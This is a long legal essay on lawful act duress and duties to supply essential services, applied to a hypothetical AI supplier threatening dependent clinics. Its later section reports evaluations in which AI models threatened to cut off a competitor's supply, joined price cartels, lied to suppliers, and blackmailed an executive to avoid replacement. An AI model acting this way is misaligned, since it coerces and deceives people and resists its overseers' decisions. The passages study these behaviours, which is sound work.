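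Second, he thought the extension would make commercial bargaining less certain. Third, he doubted that it would help many people. Companies often start disputes without a clear idea of their rights, hoping to settle on better terms, and most disputes never reach trial. A customer would have to prove that its supplier knew it was in the wrong. If the supplier had legal advice that its case was weak but arguable, the customer would usually lose.

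The second and third reasons are in tension. If customers can hardly ever prove dishonesty, the extension will hardly ever undo a contract, and suppliers will face little uncertainty. Lord Hodge could reply that even hopeless claims cost money to defend, and that customers can gain leverage by threatening to bring them. That harm is real, but smaller than a general loss of confidence in commercial contracts.

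He accepted that demands made in bad faith may not be rare in commercial life, and he used Gallaher's refusal to return the £17,000 as an example of discreditable behaviour, but he did not think duress was the answer.

### Lord Burrows and the bad faith demand

Lord Burrows wanted a narrow rule that a court could apply without judging how reprehensible anyone had been. For a case like *Times Travel*, where one side demands that the other give up a claim against it, he set two conditions:

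1. The threatening party deliberately created the other side's vulnerability to the demand, or made it worse. This is manoeuvring.
2. The demand was a bad faith demand. The threatening party had no defence to the claim and did not genuinely believe that it had one.

Lord Burrows thought that the agency satisfied the first condition. The airline already had a monopoly, had withheld a very large sum of commission, and suddenly cut the allocation before asking for the waiver. He said that this went beyond the mere use of monopoly power. The agency lost only because it failed the second condition, as Warren had found that the airline honestly believed it did not owe the 9 per cent commission. If the agency had proved that the airline did not honestly believe this, Lord Burrows would have let it rescind.

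Lord Burrows's rule works only where a legal right already exists between the parties, because otherwise there is nothing to be honest or dishonest about. David Richards had written that a lawful threat is duress when the person making it does not believe they are entitled to what they demand. Lord Burrows thought this too broad. Read literally, it would cover most negotiations. A seller who refuses to deliver without payment knows they have no right to the buyer's money until the contract exists, but they are only naming a price. It is different if the seller claims that the buyer already owes the money, knowing this is false, or makes the buyer give up a claim the seller knows is good.

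The conditions Lord Burrows set out would not cover the demand in the clinic example, because the AI supplier has not invented a debt or asked the clinic company to drop a claim. He did leave room for courts to recognise other kinds of unjustified demand in future.

One objection to a test of honesty is that suppliers will lie about what they believed. Shepherd argued that the airline would only have to assert that it thought it had a defence. Lord Burrows replied that a court need not take the airline's word. The person claiming duress has to prove bad faith, but the more unreasonable the supposed belief, the more evidence a court will want before accepting that it was genuine. If the belief is manifestly unreasonable, the defendant will in practice have to produce that evidence.

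The fuel claim shows that this protection has limits. Warren thought the agency's right to the money was clear enough to win without a trial, which is close to saying that the airline's defence was manifestly unreasonable. But he made no finding of bad faith. Shepherd accepted that the Supreme Court could not go behind the findings of fact, so the doubt about the airline's good faith worked in its favour. A trial judge with Lord Burrows's guidance might have pressed the airline harder on this point, but the sum was small compared with the main claim, and nobody knows what the answer would have been.

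### If the supplier had known it was wrong

Both tests give the same results on the facts the trial judges found, because Gallaher and the airline each honestly believed in their legal position. Lord Hodge and Lord Burrows disagreed only about how to treat a dishonest supplier.

| Case | Actual result | Lord Hodge, if the supplier had known it was wrong | Lord Burrows, if the supplier had known it was wrong |
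|---|---|---|---|
| CTN v Gallaher | CTN loses | CTN still loses, because Gallaher only used its power as sole distributor | CTN recovers the £17,000, because Gallaher dishonestly claimed a debt from a buyer it must have known was exceptionally vulnerable |
| Times Travel | The agency loses | The agency still loses, because cutting tickets and giving notice were only uses of monopoly power | The agency can rescind, because the airline made it weaker and then demanded the waiver in bad faith |

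Lord Burrows's answer in the CTN row is harder to fit to his own rule. Gallaher had done nothing to weaken CTN before making its demand, so there was no manoeuvring. Lord Burrows admitted this, but thought that Gallaher's knowledge of CTN's existing weakness, combined with a claim for a debt it knew to be false, would be closely comparable to manoeuvring. He said he did not have to decide the point.

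This brings him close to treating abuse of a monopoly as duress when the abuse includes dishonesty about an existing right, so Lord Hodge's worry that the rule might expand is understandable. But the rule would still have left Gallaher free to raise its prices or stop selling to CTN altogether.

Lord Hodge allowed two exceptions. CTN might have won if Gallaher had used reprehensible means to put it in a weak position, or if the case had come within equity's separate rules on unconscionable bargains, which Times Travel did not rely on. His views on dishonest suppliers were not strictly necessary to the result, and he said so about his comments on CTN. But three other Supreme Court judges agreed with him, so a lower court would probably follow them.

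### Whose rule is less certain?

Lord Burrows and Lord Hodge each accused the other of making commercial law less predictable. Lord Burrows complained that words like "reprehensible", "unconscionable" and "illegitimate means" give businesses little guidance. Lord Hodge also referred to "bad faith" without defining it, and Lord Burrows could not see how this fitted with Lord Hodge's rejection of a general duty of good faith.

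This complaint can be tested against *The Cenk K*, where, as in *Times Travel*, a party that had broken a contract and owed money refused further supply unless the other side gave up its claim. If the airline had known that it owed the money, the main difference between the cases would have been that the shipowners in *The Cenk K* had lulled Tube City with assurances. Lord Hodge thought this difference decisive, but Lord Burrows thought the airline's conduct seemed to fall within Lord Hodge's own second category.

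When Lord Hodge explained why the airline's conduct was not reprehensible, he did not mention that it had refused to let the father take away a draft. Earlier in his judgment, he had described a Canadian case in which the court gave weight to the fact that a consultant could take a draft away and get legal advice. His judgment does not settle whether a supplier can safely deny a customer time to see a lawyer.

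But Lord Hodge's standard is high, which limits much of the uncertainty. A supplier that gives the notice its contract requires, tells no lies and makes no misleading promises can be fairly confident that the courts will uphold its bargain, however desperate the customer is. The hard cases are those where the supplier has also done something questionable, which a careful company can usually avoid.

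One objection to Lord Burrows's rule is that beliefs are hard to prove, especially those of companies whose managers and lawyers may disagree. If the airline's lawyers had told it that it had a 30 per cent chance of defeating the commission claim, it would not be obvious whether the airline could "genuinely believe" that it had a defence. Lord Hodge took the rule to cover only suppliers who knew, with little or no doubt, that they were in the wrong. On that reading, the rule would not cover the airline or most other companies with an arguable case.

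This uncertainty also affects the agency more than the airline, because the airline knows what it believed, while the agency may not know whether it can prove it. If the purpose of certainty is to let negotiators know what they may do, Lord Burrows's rule is fairly clear for a supplier, which must not use a threat to collect a debt or escape a claim when it knows it has no case. Honest companies can easily follow this rule, though they may still have to spend money defending their honesty in court.

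Lord Hodge had a better argument, which was that under the rule a court would undo the waiver but enforce a new contract that left the agency in the same position. Suppose the airline had known that it owed the agency £1.2 million, and had paid. It could then have offered a new contract for a fee of £1.2 million. Lord Burrows accepted that demanding money for a new contract is ordinary bargaining, yet the agency would have ended up with the same contract and the same amount of money as if it had signed the waiver.

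Lord Burrows replied that only the waiver involves dishonesty about an existing right. This answer is a little weak by itself, since the airline might openly admit that it owes the money and still insist on the waiver. He could have added that withholding a debt also weakens the creditor's bargaining position. An agency that has received £1.2 million can refuse the fee and use the money to survive while it looks for other airlines to represent, whereas an agency still waiting for the money has to negotiate without it. The two deals are equivalent only if the agency has nowhere else to go, however much cash it has. Neither judge's rule gives such a customer much protection, because the supplier can raise the price.

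Under Lord Hodge's rule, a supplier that relies only on its bargaining power can be almost certain of keeping what it gets. Under Lord Burrows's rule, it would keep what it got by hard bargaining but could lose what it got by enforcing a claim that it knew to be false. The majority's choice protects the finality of contracts but leaves in place the result that troubled Sir Donald Nicholls. Gallaher only found out later that it was wrong, but on Lord Hodge's view CTN would have had no claim in duress even if Gallaher had known from the beginning.

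## When is a threat to cut off an essential service unlawful from the start?

Gallaher and the airline each had a legal right to stop supplying, and they won partly for that reason. Lord Justice Steyn said that Gallaher's demand and its threat to withdraw credit were together "neither a breach of contract nor a tort". If some rule had obliged Gallaher to keep giving CTN credit, the threat would have been unlawful, and CTN could have claimed ordinary economic duress. Lord Scarman thought that the law treats a threat of unlawful action as "illegitimate, whatever the demand", words the UK Supreme Court quoted in *Times Travel*.

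A dependent customer should therefore look for a duty to supply before considering lawful act duress. If it finds one, it can largely avoid the arguments about reprehensible conduct and bad faith on which Times Travel lost. It must still prove that the threat caused it to agree and that it had no reasonable alternative. Judges have sometimes also asked whether a party that threatened to break a contract acted in good faith, but the customer's position is still much stronger than it would be under lawful act duress.

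*Smith v William Charlick Ltd*, a 1924 decision of the High Court of Australia, shows that the outcome can depend on whether the supplier has a duty to supply. The government controlled the sale of wheat, and a buyer paid money it did not owe because it feared that the government would otherwise refuse to sell to it. Most of the judges held that the government had no duty to sell to any particular person, though one dissented. All of them agreed that someone who pays only to avert "some great evil" cannot recover the money on that ground, even if both sides know that it is not due. English law is now a little more generous because it accepts lawful act duress, but on Lord Hodge's view a dishonest Gallaher would still have kept the money.

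The duty must also prohibit the threatened act itself. The airline had broken its contract by not paying commission, but Times Travel did not argue that this breach amounted to unlawful act duress, and Lord Burrows thought it was right not to. The agency signed because it was about to lose its supply of tickets, and the airline was free to stop selling them.

Legislatures did not write the rules below specifically for AI suppliers, but several are broad enough to cover them. In the clinic example, the AI supplier must keep the system running during the 2-month notice period and must not hold on to patients' records. It probably has no duty to continue after that, unless it is large enough to count as dominant under competition law.

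### Duties in the contract

The most common source of a duty to supply is the contract itself. In *Duress by Threatened Breach of Contract*, Sutton asked what someone may do to persuade the other party to change an existing contract. He argued that the law can protect contract rights effectively only if it controls undue pressure. A customer's right to two more months of service is of little use if the supplier can switch the service off until the customer agrees to new terms.

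If the AI supplier had told the directors to sign by Friday or lose the booking system on Saturday, it would have been threatening to break the contract, as the shipyard did in *The Atlantic Baron*. The clinic company could then claim ordinary duress. The supplier might reply that the directors could have asked a court to order it to keep the system on. Courts can make such orders quickly, but this one would last only until the notice period ended, and the clinics would then face losing the system again.

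The supplier might also argue that the directors signed because of the lawful notice and would have done so without the Saturday deadline. The clinic company would have a reasonable answer, because an unlawful threat only has to be a significant cause of the agreement. But a supplier with competent lawyers would avoid the problem by giving proper notice and keeping the service running until the notice expired.

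When a contract does not cover how it ends, English courts often imply a term that either side must give reasonable notice. A company that needed 14 months to replace a service could then argue for a long notice period. The clinic company cannot use this argument, because its contract fixes the notice at 2 months, and courts are reluctant to rewrite a period that two businesses agreed.

The directors should have negotiated an exit clause, which requires a supplier to continue the service for a set time after notice ends, and usually to help with the move. If the clinic company's contract had promised the extra 7 months of service it needed, a threat to leave at the end of month 2 would have been a threat to breach the contract.

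When a supplier handles personal data for a customer, UK data protection law requires their contract to make the supplier delete or return the data when the contract ends, whichever the customer chooses. If the AI supplier threatened to keep the patients' records, it would therefore be threatening to act unlawfully. Getting the records back would help the clinics move to another system, but they would still not have one in time.

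### Carriers, innkeepers and a London dock

The common law has long obliged a few trades to serve anyone who can pay. An innkeeper with a free room must take in a traveller. A common carrier, which offers to carry goods for the general public, must carry them for a reasonable charge.

In *Allnutt v Inglis* (1810), the judges applied similar reasoning to a warehouse. The London Dock Company had the only warehouses in the port where importers could store wine before paying customs duty on it. The company refused to take an importer's wine because he would not pay its rates. The court held that, because of this monopoly, the company had to accept the wine for a reasonable charge.

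In *Great Western Railway v Sutton* (1869), a duty like this allowed a customer to recover an overcharge. Sutton packed many people's small parcels together, and the railway charged him more than other customers, although an Act of Parliament required equal charges. Mr Justice Willes, who advised the House of Lords, thought that if someone has to overpay for a service the law already entitles him to, he has paid under compulsion. On this view, the court does not have to decide how harshly the railway treated him. The decision was among the authorities before the Court of Exchequer (Ireland) in *The Great Southern and Western Railway Company v Henry Robertson* (1878), a dispute about the carriage of military stores and money paid by compulsion.

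A court could in theory apply the rule from the dock case to AI. The clinics need their booking system in much the same way that the importer needed the warehouse, and the judges in 1810 did not limit their reasoning to wine. If the AI supplier had to serve the clinics for a reasonable charge, it could not demand a majority of the board seats instead.

But the dock company was the only business in the port that could legally provide the service. The AI supplier may have many competitors that a new clinic could choose, while existing clinics are stuck because changing systems takes 14 months. The judges' preference for leaving monopolies to Parliament also makes an extension unlikely. Lord Hodge was speaking of traders who are not otherwise breaking the law, so his reasoning does not affect the old duties, but it gives judges little support for creating new ones.

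### Water

Parliament has gone much further for some essential services, such as water. Section 61 of the Water Industry Act 1991, *Disconnections for non-payment of charges*, lets a water company cut off an occupier who has not paid within 7 days of receiving a notice. In the 2017 version, an occupier who disputes the bill can send a counter-notice within those 7 days. The company then cannot cut off the supply until it can enforce a court judgment for the money or the occupier breaks an agreement to settle the dispute.

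CTN had no such protection. If the water rules had applied to cigarette distributors, Gallaher would have had to sue over the disputed bill before threatening to withdraw CTN's credit, and it would have lost the case.

The *Water Industry Act 1999* added a list of premises that water companies may not disconnect for non-payment, including people's homes, hospitals, schools, care homes, and premises where a registered doctor provides medical services. It also made it an offence to fit a device that restricts the flow of water to such premises in order to enforce payment. In its *Disconnections and reconnections code of practice*, Thames Water explains that the list protects some business customers because they serve people who may be vulnerable, or because disconnecting them would create a health and safety risk.

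The clinics would be on this list as long as registered doctors treat patients there. A water company could not cut off their supply even after months of unpaid bills, but the AI supplier can stop their prescribing checks even if they have paid every bill on time. Patients could be harmed in both cases. The law treats them differently because Parliament made the list for water, and a court cannot extend it to software.

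### Customers who have run out of money

Insolvency law has rules against using an essential supply as leverage, and some of them cover software. The Gazette's *The continuation of supplies during insolvency proceedings* describes the problem that led to them. Before 1986, a gas, electricity or water supplier could refuse to keep supplying an insolvent company until it received full payment of the company's old bills. If a liquidator needed electricity to finish a factory's last orders, for example, the electricity company could insist on recovering everything it was owed, while other creditors received a small fraction of their debts.

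Section 233 of the *Insolvency Act 1986* forbids suppliers of essential services from making payment of a company's old bills a condition of further supply once the company has entered liquidation, administration (in which an outside insolvency practitioner takes over running the company) or certain similar procedures. Suppliers may still insist that the practitioner personally guarantees payment for new supplies.

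The essential services now include software, technical help with IT, and data storage and processing, where they enable something to be done electronically. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes this definition as wide and meant to keep up with new technology. An AI system that runs booking and billing seems to fit it. A 2013 provision, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Power to add to supplies protected under Insolvency Act 1986*, also lets ministers add other electronic supplies by order, so they could name AI services without a new Act.

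Two later sections limit when a supplier can end its contract. Section 233A covers the same essential supplies. It cancels terms that let a supplier end the contract because the customer has entered administration or a voluntary arrangement, which is a deal with creditors about the company's debts. The supplier can still end the contract if the practitioner agrees, if a court finds that continuing would cause the supplier hardship, or if the customer fails to pay for new supplies within 28 days of the due date.

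Section 233B, *Protection of supplies of goods and services*, extends similar protection to goods and services generally and covers more procedures, including a moratorium, which gives a company temporary protection from its creditors while its directors stay in charge. A supplier that gained a right to end the contract before the procedure began, for example because the customer missed a payment, cannot use that right while the procedure lasts. A schedule of exceptions, also headed *Protection of supplies of goods and services* (2020), gives priority to the rules on essential supplies where the two sets of rules overlap.

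These rules could have changed the result in a case like CTN's. If CTN had been in administration under the present law, Gallaher could not have required it to pay an outstanding bill before selling it more cigarettes, even if Gallaher honestly and correctly believed that CTN owed the money. Parliament banned this particular demand without any test of honesty or reprehensible conduct.

The clinic company would gain much less. If its directors obtained a moratorium on the day the supplier gave notice, section 233B would stop the supplier from leaving because of the moratorium or an earlier missed payment. But the supplier can leave on 2 months' notice without relying on either, so on the wording of the section the service would still end after month 2. The ban on demanding payment of old bills would not help either, because the supplier wants seats on the board.

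The rules would matter more if the contract ran for a fixed term and the supplier could end it early only for a missed payment. In administration, the supplier could not rely on an old missed payment, and would normally have to keep supplying the clinics as long as they paid their new bills. But the administrator would take over management of the company from the directors, and seats on the board would be worth much less to the supplier during the administration.

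### Refusing to supply as an abuse of dominance

Chapter II of the Competition Act 1998, which Parliament passed five years after CTN lost its appeal, forbids a company to abuse a dominant position in a market. The victim can sue for damages or ask for an order to stop the abuse. If ending the clinics' service would be an abuse, the threat to end it would be unlawful, and the victim could also claim ordinary duress.

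The best-known European case on refusal is *Bronner* (1998), about a newspaper publisher that would not let a rival use its nationwide home-delivery network. According to Dirkzwager's *Platforms of dominant companies and mandatory interoperability*, the European Court of Justice required three things before such a refusal could be an abuse:

1. The refusal would probably leave no competition in the market where the business seeking access operates.
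2. The dominant company has no objective reason for refusing.
3. The business seeking access cannot do without it, because no substitute exists or could be created.

The clinic company would struggle to meet these conditions. Its 40 clinics might close, but other clinics would still compete with each other. The system can also be replaced, though not in time. Arnold & Porter (2025), another law firm, quotes the court's requirement that there be "no actual or potential substitute" for the delivery scheme, and the clinics' new system is at least a potential substitute.

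The court relaxed the third condition in February 2025. The energy company Enel wanted its app for finding and reserving electric car charging points to work on Android Auto, Google's system for showing phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused, and the Italian competition authority fined it more than €102 million. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a refusal can be an abuse even when the platform is not indispensable to the app, as long as the dominant company built the platform for others to use as well as itself, access would make the app more attractive to consumers, and the refusal could hinder competition.

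Google could still justify refusing if it had no template for this kind of app and making one would be technically impossible or compromise the platform's security. Otherwise it had to develop a template within a reasonable time, and might be entitled to appropriate payment. The court was answering questions from an Italian court, which still had to decide the dispute.

This decision helps businesses that build products on someone else's AI platform. An AI supplier sells access to its system to outside customers, so it could not easily claim to have built the system only for itself. But the clinics would still need to show harm to competition, and their complaint is mostly about harm to themselves. English courts may take account of European rulings made after 2020 but do not have to follow them.

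An older European case, *United Brands* (1978), is closer to the clinics' position. A dominant banana company stopped supplying a Danish distributor that had taken part in a rival's advertising campaign. The court held that a dominant company cannot cut off a long-standing customer that follows normal commercial practice and places ordinary orders. The clinic company is also a long-standing customer, and the supplier's only complaint is the company's refusal to give it control of the board.

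Chapter II also helps the clinics because it covers demands as well as refusals. One of its examples of abuse is making a contract conditional on extra obligations unconnected to the contract's subject. A supplier would struggle to explain what the right to appoint directors has to do with booking appointments. A dominant AI supplier would therefore take a serious legal risk by demanding that right, even if it had a good commercial reason for ending the service.

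All of this depends on dominance, which the clinics would probably find hardest to prove. European courts presume that a company with half of a market is dominant unless there are exceptional circumstances. If the AI supplier makes 15 per cent of clinic system sales, it is almost certainly not dominant in that market. The clinics could argue that the relevant market contains only customers who already use this supplier's system and cannot leave quickly. Courts have sometimes accepted markets this narrow, such as spare parts that fit only one brand of machine. The supplier would answer that the clinics had plenty of choice when they signed and could have insisted on a longer notice period.

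James Edelman and Elise Bant, whose Australian textbook Lord Hodge quoted in *Times Travel*, oppose using duress against commercial threats that competition law allows, because they think it would interfere with the careful distinctions in the competition rules. Their argument is strong when a supplier is dominant and a court or regulator has considered its conduct and found it acceptable. It is weaker for a supplier with 15 per cent of the market. Chapter II does not regulate how fairly such a supplier treats its customers, so the lack of a prohibition is little evidence that the threat was acceptable.

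### Digital markets and cloud switching

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives the UK's Competition and Markets Authority a more direct power over the largest technology companies. The authority can designate a company as having strategic market status in a digital activity and then impose rules on how the company treats customers, including a requirement to trade on fair and reasonable terms. A company qualifies only if its turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK, and if it has substantial and entrenched market power.

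The authority made its first designations in October 2025, covering Google's general search service and the mobile platforms of Apple and Google. The search designation included the AI-written summaries in Google's results but not its Gemini assistant. None of the designations covered AI systems that businesses buy to run their operations. The Act could cover such a system if one supplier came to dominate the market, but most specialist suppliers of clinic software would fall far below the turnover threshold.

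The EU Data Act's rules on switching between cloud services have applied since September 2025. They cover software used over the internet, so they probably cover an AI booking system delivered this way. A customer need not give more than 2 months' notice to start switching to another provider. The old provider must then help with the move and keep the service running during a transition period, normally of up to 30 days. The customer can extend this period once, for as long as it considers appropriate.

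These rules protect customers in the EU, so they would not help clinics in England. If the clinics were in Dublin, the directors could respond to the supplier's threat by starting a switch and extending the transition until the replacement was ready in month 14. The supplier would argue that its own notice had ended the contract in month 2, and that the Act gives customers only a right to leave. This objection is serious because the Act is mainly meant to stop providers from trapping customers who want to leave, and the clinics' problem is that they cannot leave soon enough.

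## Can an AI system make such a threat, and whose threat is it in law?

In the clinic example, people at the AI supplier decide to use the clinics' dependence against them. An AI system that negotiates for a supplier could make the same threat without anyone telling it to, and at least one has done so in a simulation. The real cases below, in which someone cut off a service or reportedly threatened to, involve companies and a government.

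### A vending business with a captive customer

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation from the AI-testing company Andon Labs, several AI models run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year and can email each other. In April 2026 Anthropic reported how an early version of its Claude Mythos Preview had behaved there against two older Claude models. The early version made a competitor dependent on it for wholesale stock, then threatened to cut off the supply to dictate the competitor's prices. Neither of the older models did this.

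The instructions pushed the models towards ruthless behaviour. Each model was instructed to make more profit than its rivals and warned that all but the most profitable would be shut down after a year. Anthropic gave no figure for how often the model made such threats. Andon Labs did not test the final version, which did somewhat better in Anthropic's other tests of how models treat people. The result shows that a model under pressure to win can arrive at this tactic by itself, but it is little evidence of how common the tactic would be in ordinary use.

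If a real vending company did this in England, its customer would probably not need the law of duress. An agreement between competitors to fix prices is almost always void under the Competition Act 1998, so the customer could ignore it. The clinic company could not do the same, because a contract giving a supplier seats on the board is not void.

A later model, Claude Fable 5, also wrote in its reasoning that it could profit from a competitor while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain", according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Andon Labs described this as a plan and did not report a threat. But carrying it out would have been manoeuvring, the first of Lord Burrows's two conditions in *Times Travel*.

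Models released between and after these two have not all behaved the same way. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 considered and rejected price-fixing about thirty times. Its predecessor, Opus 5, had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games.

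But Opus 5.5 did lie to its suppliers. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning showed it had made the number up. Under Lord Hodge's test, lies like this could matter more than a bare threat to stop supplying.

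### Blackmail in a simulated office

The best-known experiments on threats by AI models are in Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in 2025. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the job of managing email at a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. In the main version, Anthropic had also told the model to promote American interests, and its replacement would pursue different goals. Anthropic ran each model 100 times and counted how often it used the affair to try to avoid being replaced.

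The table gives the results for five of the models. In the middle column, the model had no assigned goal and its replacement had the same aims as the company.

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | about 0% | 0% |

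These rates don't predict how often models would blackmail people in real offices. Anthropic had repeatedly rewritten the scenario to make two of its models more likely to misbehave, and it had removed the honest alternatives. For example, the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

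When Anthropic added instructions that included a ban on using personal affairs as leverage, Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 per cent. In another version, Anthropic asked the model to consider first whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it stated that it was being tested. This may mean that tests understate the problem, though Anthropic warned that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour.

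The threat in these experiments was to reveal a secret, so it is closer to the old cases about threats to prosecute a relative than to a supplier's threat to stop supplying. There was also no bargain, because an executive who gave in would leave the system running and could change his mind the next day without a court's help. The company's own email system made the threat, so the company had no other party to sue. The law of duress would be just as irrelevant if the clinic company ran its own booking system on its own computers and that system behaved like this.

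Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on this test, meaning that none of them blackmailed anyone in it. The paper also explains how the company achieved this and why a perfect score is not conclusive. Kutasov and colleagues think the earlier models misbehaved mainly because their safety training consisted almost entirely of chat conversations, with hardly any examples of a model using tools to act. In an unfamiliar situation, the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous machines.

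Kutasov and colleagues first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in similar situations. This reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22 to only 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3 per cent. Training on conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma worked just as well with far less data, even though they hardly resembled the tests.

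This matters for threats to withhold a service because a supplier cannot train a model on every kind of leverage the model might discover. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations like the blackmail test and hardly ever failed it. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. The early Mythos Preview made its supply threat in a long competition between several models, a setting in which Anthropic admitted its testing was limited.

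Anthropic has also addressed such cases in its constitution for Claude, a document published in January 2026 that describes the character and conduct it hopes the model will have. The constitution allows Claude to refuse tasks it finds wrong, but warns that refusing can be unsafe if Claude uses it as leverage to gain wider influence. It says an objection should aim at not taking part rather than at steering what everyone else does. A model that followed this could decline to write a misleading letter to patients, but it could not threaten to stop handling appointments until the clinics changed their management.

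The constitution governs the model's refusals rather than the company's, and it is not a promise to the clinics. If managers at an AI supplier decide to end a contract unless they get seats on the board, the model's good behavior does not stop them.

### Companies and governments with a switch

In February 2025 Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that American negotiators seeking a deal on Ukraine's critical minerals had raised the possibility of cutting off the country's access to Starlink. Ukraine's army relied heavily on the satellite internet service, which is run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk said the report was false. The two countries signed a minerals agreement at the end of April, and the service stayed on.

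If Reuters was right, this is the closest real example to the clinic case, because someone threatened to cut off an essential service to get something unrelated to it. Nobody tested whether the threat was lawful. Poland was paying for many of the terminals, so shutting them off might have broken SpaceX's agreements with the Polish government, depending on their terms. The threat also came from a government that did not run the service.

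Microsoft suspended Nayara Energy's access to services including its email after the European Union imposed sanctions on the Indian oil refiner in July 2025. Microsoft apparently made no demand. Nayara, which is about 49 per cent owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for the services and that European sanctions did not justify the suspension in India. Microsoft restored access within about a week, before the court had decided whether it had been entitled to suspend it.

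Nayara complained of breach of contract. It could not have claimed duress, because Microsoft did not ask it to sign or pay anything. The case still helps show how dependent a company can be, since even a large refiner went to court within days of losing its office software.

In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, a tool for writing software, OpenAI said it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date. A company is normally free to stop dealing with a customer whose new owner it does not want to supply, provided that it respects the contract. If OpenAI's decision is final, it is not a threat for the purposes of duress, because Cursor cannot avoid the loss by agreeing to something. It would become a threat if OpenAI offered to keep supplying Cursor in return for a concession.

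The length of notice also matters. OpenAI's proposed date was about 11 weeks away, slightly more than the clinics' 2 months. A software company that can switch to another model in a few weeks would have a reasonable alternative, so its duress claim would fail even if the supplier had behaved badly.

### The system is not a party

A legal person is someone or something that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Human beings and companies are legal persons in England, but AI systems are not. The Law Commission, the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, said so in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, started from the same position in its draft statement on liability for harm caused by AI, published for consultation in January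 2026.

The Law Commission raised the possibility of giving some AI systems legal personality. This could help where a system causes harm and no human or company is clearly responsible. But developers might use the system to avoid liability, leaving victims to sue something with no money. The paper proposed no reforms, so for now a threat sent by an AI system has no legal author unless it can be attributed to a person or company.

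In the clinic example, the threat would normally be the supplier's in law. English courts have long held businesses to what their machines do. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a driver took a ticket from an automatic machine at a car park entrance, and the Court of Appeal held that he had made a contract with the company, although he had dealt with no employee. The company had put the machine there to deal with customers, as an AI supplier does when it uses a system to negotiate renewals.

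In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, and the tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate him. The case was a small claim and does not bind English courts, but an English judge seems unlikely to be more sympathetic to the argument.

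The supplier could argue more plausibly that nobody had authorised the threat. Suppose its AI account manager, without the supplier's managers knowing, emails the clinics and threatens to end their contract in two months unless they give the supplier a majority of the board. If only a company officer can give notice under the contract, the system could not carry out the threat. But the clinic directors would have no way to know that the managers were unaware of the email, and would reasonably read it as the supplier's position.

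The managers would also find out before they benefited from the threat. Someone has to fill a board seat, and UK company law requires at least one director to be a human being, so the supplier would have to choose people to appoint. If the supplier learns how the system obtained the right to appoint them and then uses that right, it will struggle to disown the threat.

The clinics may even be better off if the managers really did know nothing. The email said that the supplier would end the contract, which is a statement of the supplier's intention. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), the Court of Appeal held that misstating an intention is misstating a fact. If nobody at the supplier had decided to end the contract, and the system had no power to end it, the email was false, and the directors could ask to rescind for misrepresentation without having to show that the pressure was illegitimate.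 The shipowners in *The Siboen and The Sibotre* won on misrepresentation after failing to prove duress.

This does not work if the supplier had given the system power to end contracts, because the statement would then be true and the clinics would again be in the same position as CTN and Times Travel.

### Whose honesty counts?

A supplier's honesty matters under Lord Burrows's rule, and in any claim that the supplier lied. It is not at issue in the demand for board seats, but it would be if the system had instead billed the clinics for £300,000 they did not owe and threatened to end the contract unless they paid. Whether that demand was made in bad faith depends on whether the supplier genuinely believed the clinics owed the money, and the supplier may never have thought about it.

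The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). B2C2 used a program to trade on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault on the exchange cut off its supply of outside prices. B2C2's program had a fallback price for times when it had too little data, and it sold ether at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange's software was buying automatically for customers whose positions it was closing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

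Quoine argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 had taken advantage of it. No human knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority said it was the programmer's, because the programs were deterministic. The same input always gave the same output, so the programs did only what their programmers had told them to do. The court considered what B2C2's programmer knew from the time he wrote the program until the trades. He had chosen the fallback price to protect B2C2 and had not expected to exploit anyone's mistake, so B2C2 won on this issue.

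That reasoning fits an AI system badly. A language model can give different responses to the same message, and nobody at the AI supplier wrote code that specified how to handle this bill. A court looking for the programmer's belief about the £300,000 would find that the programmer had none.

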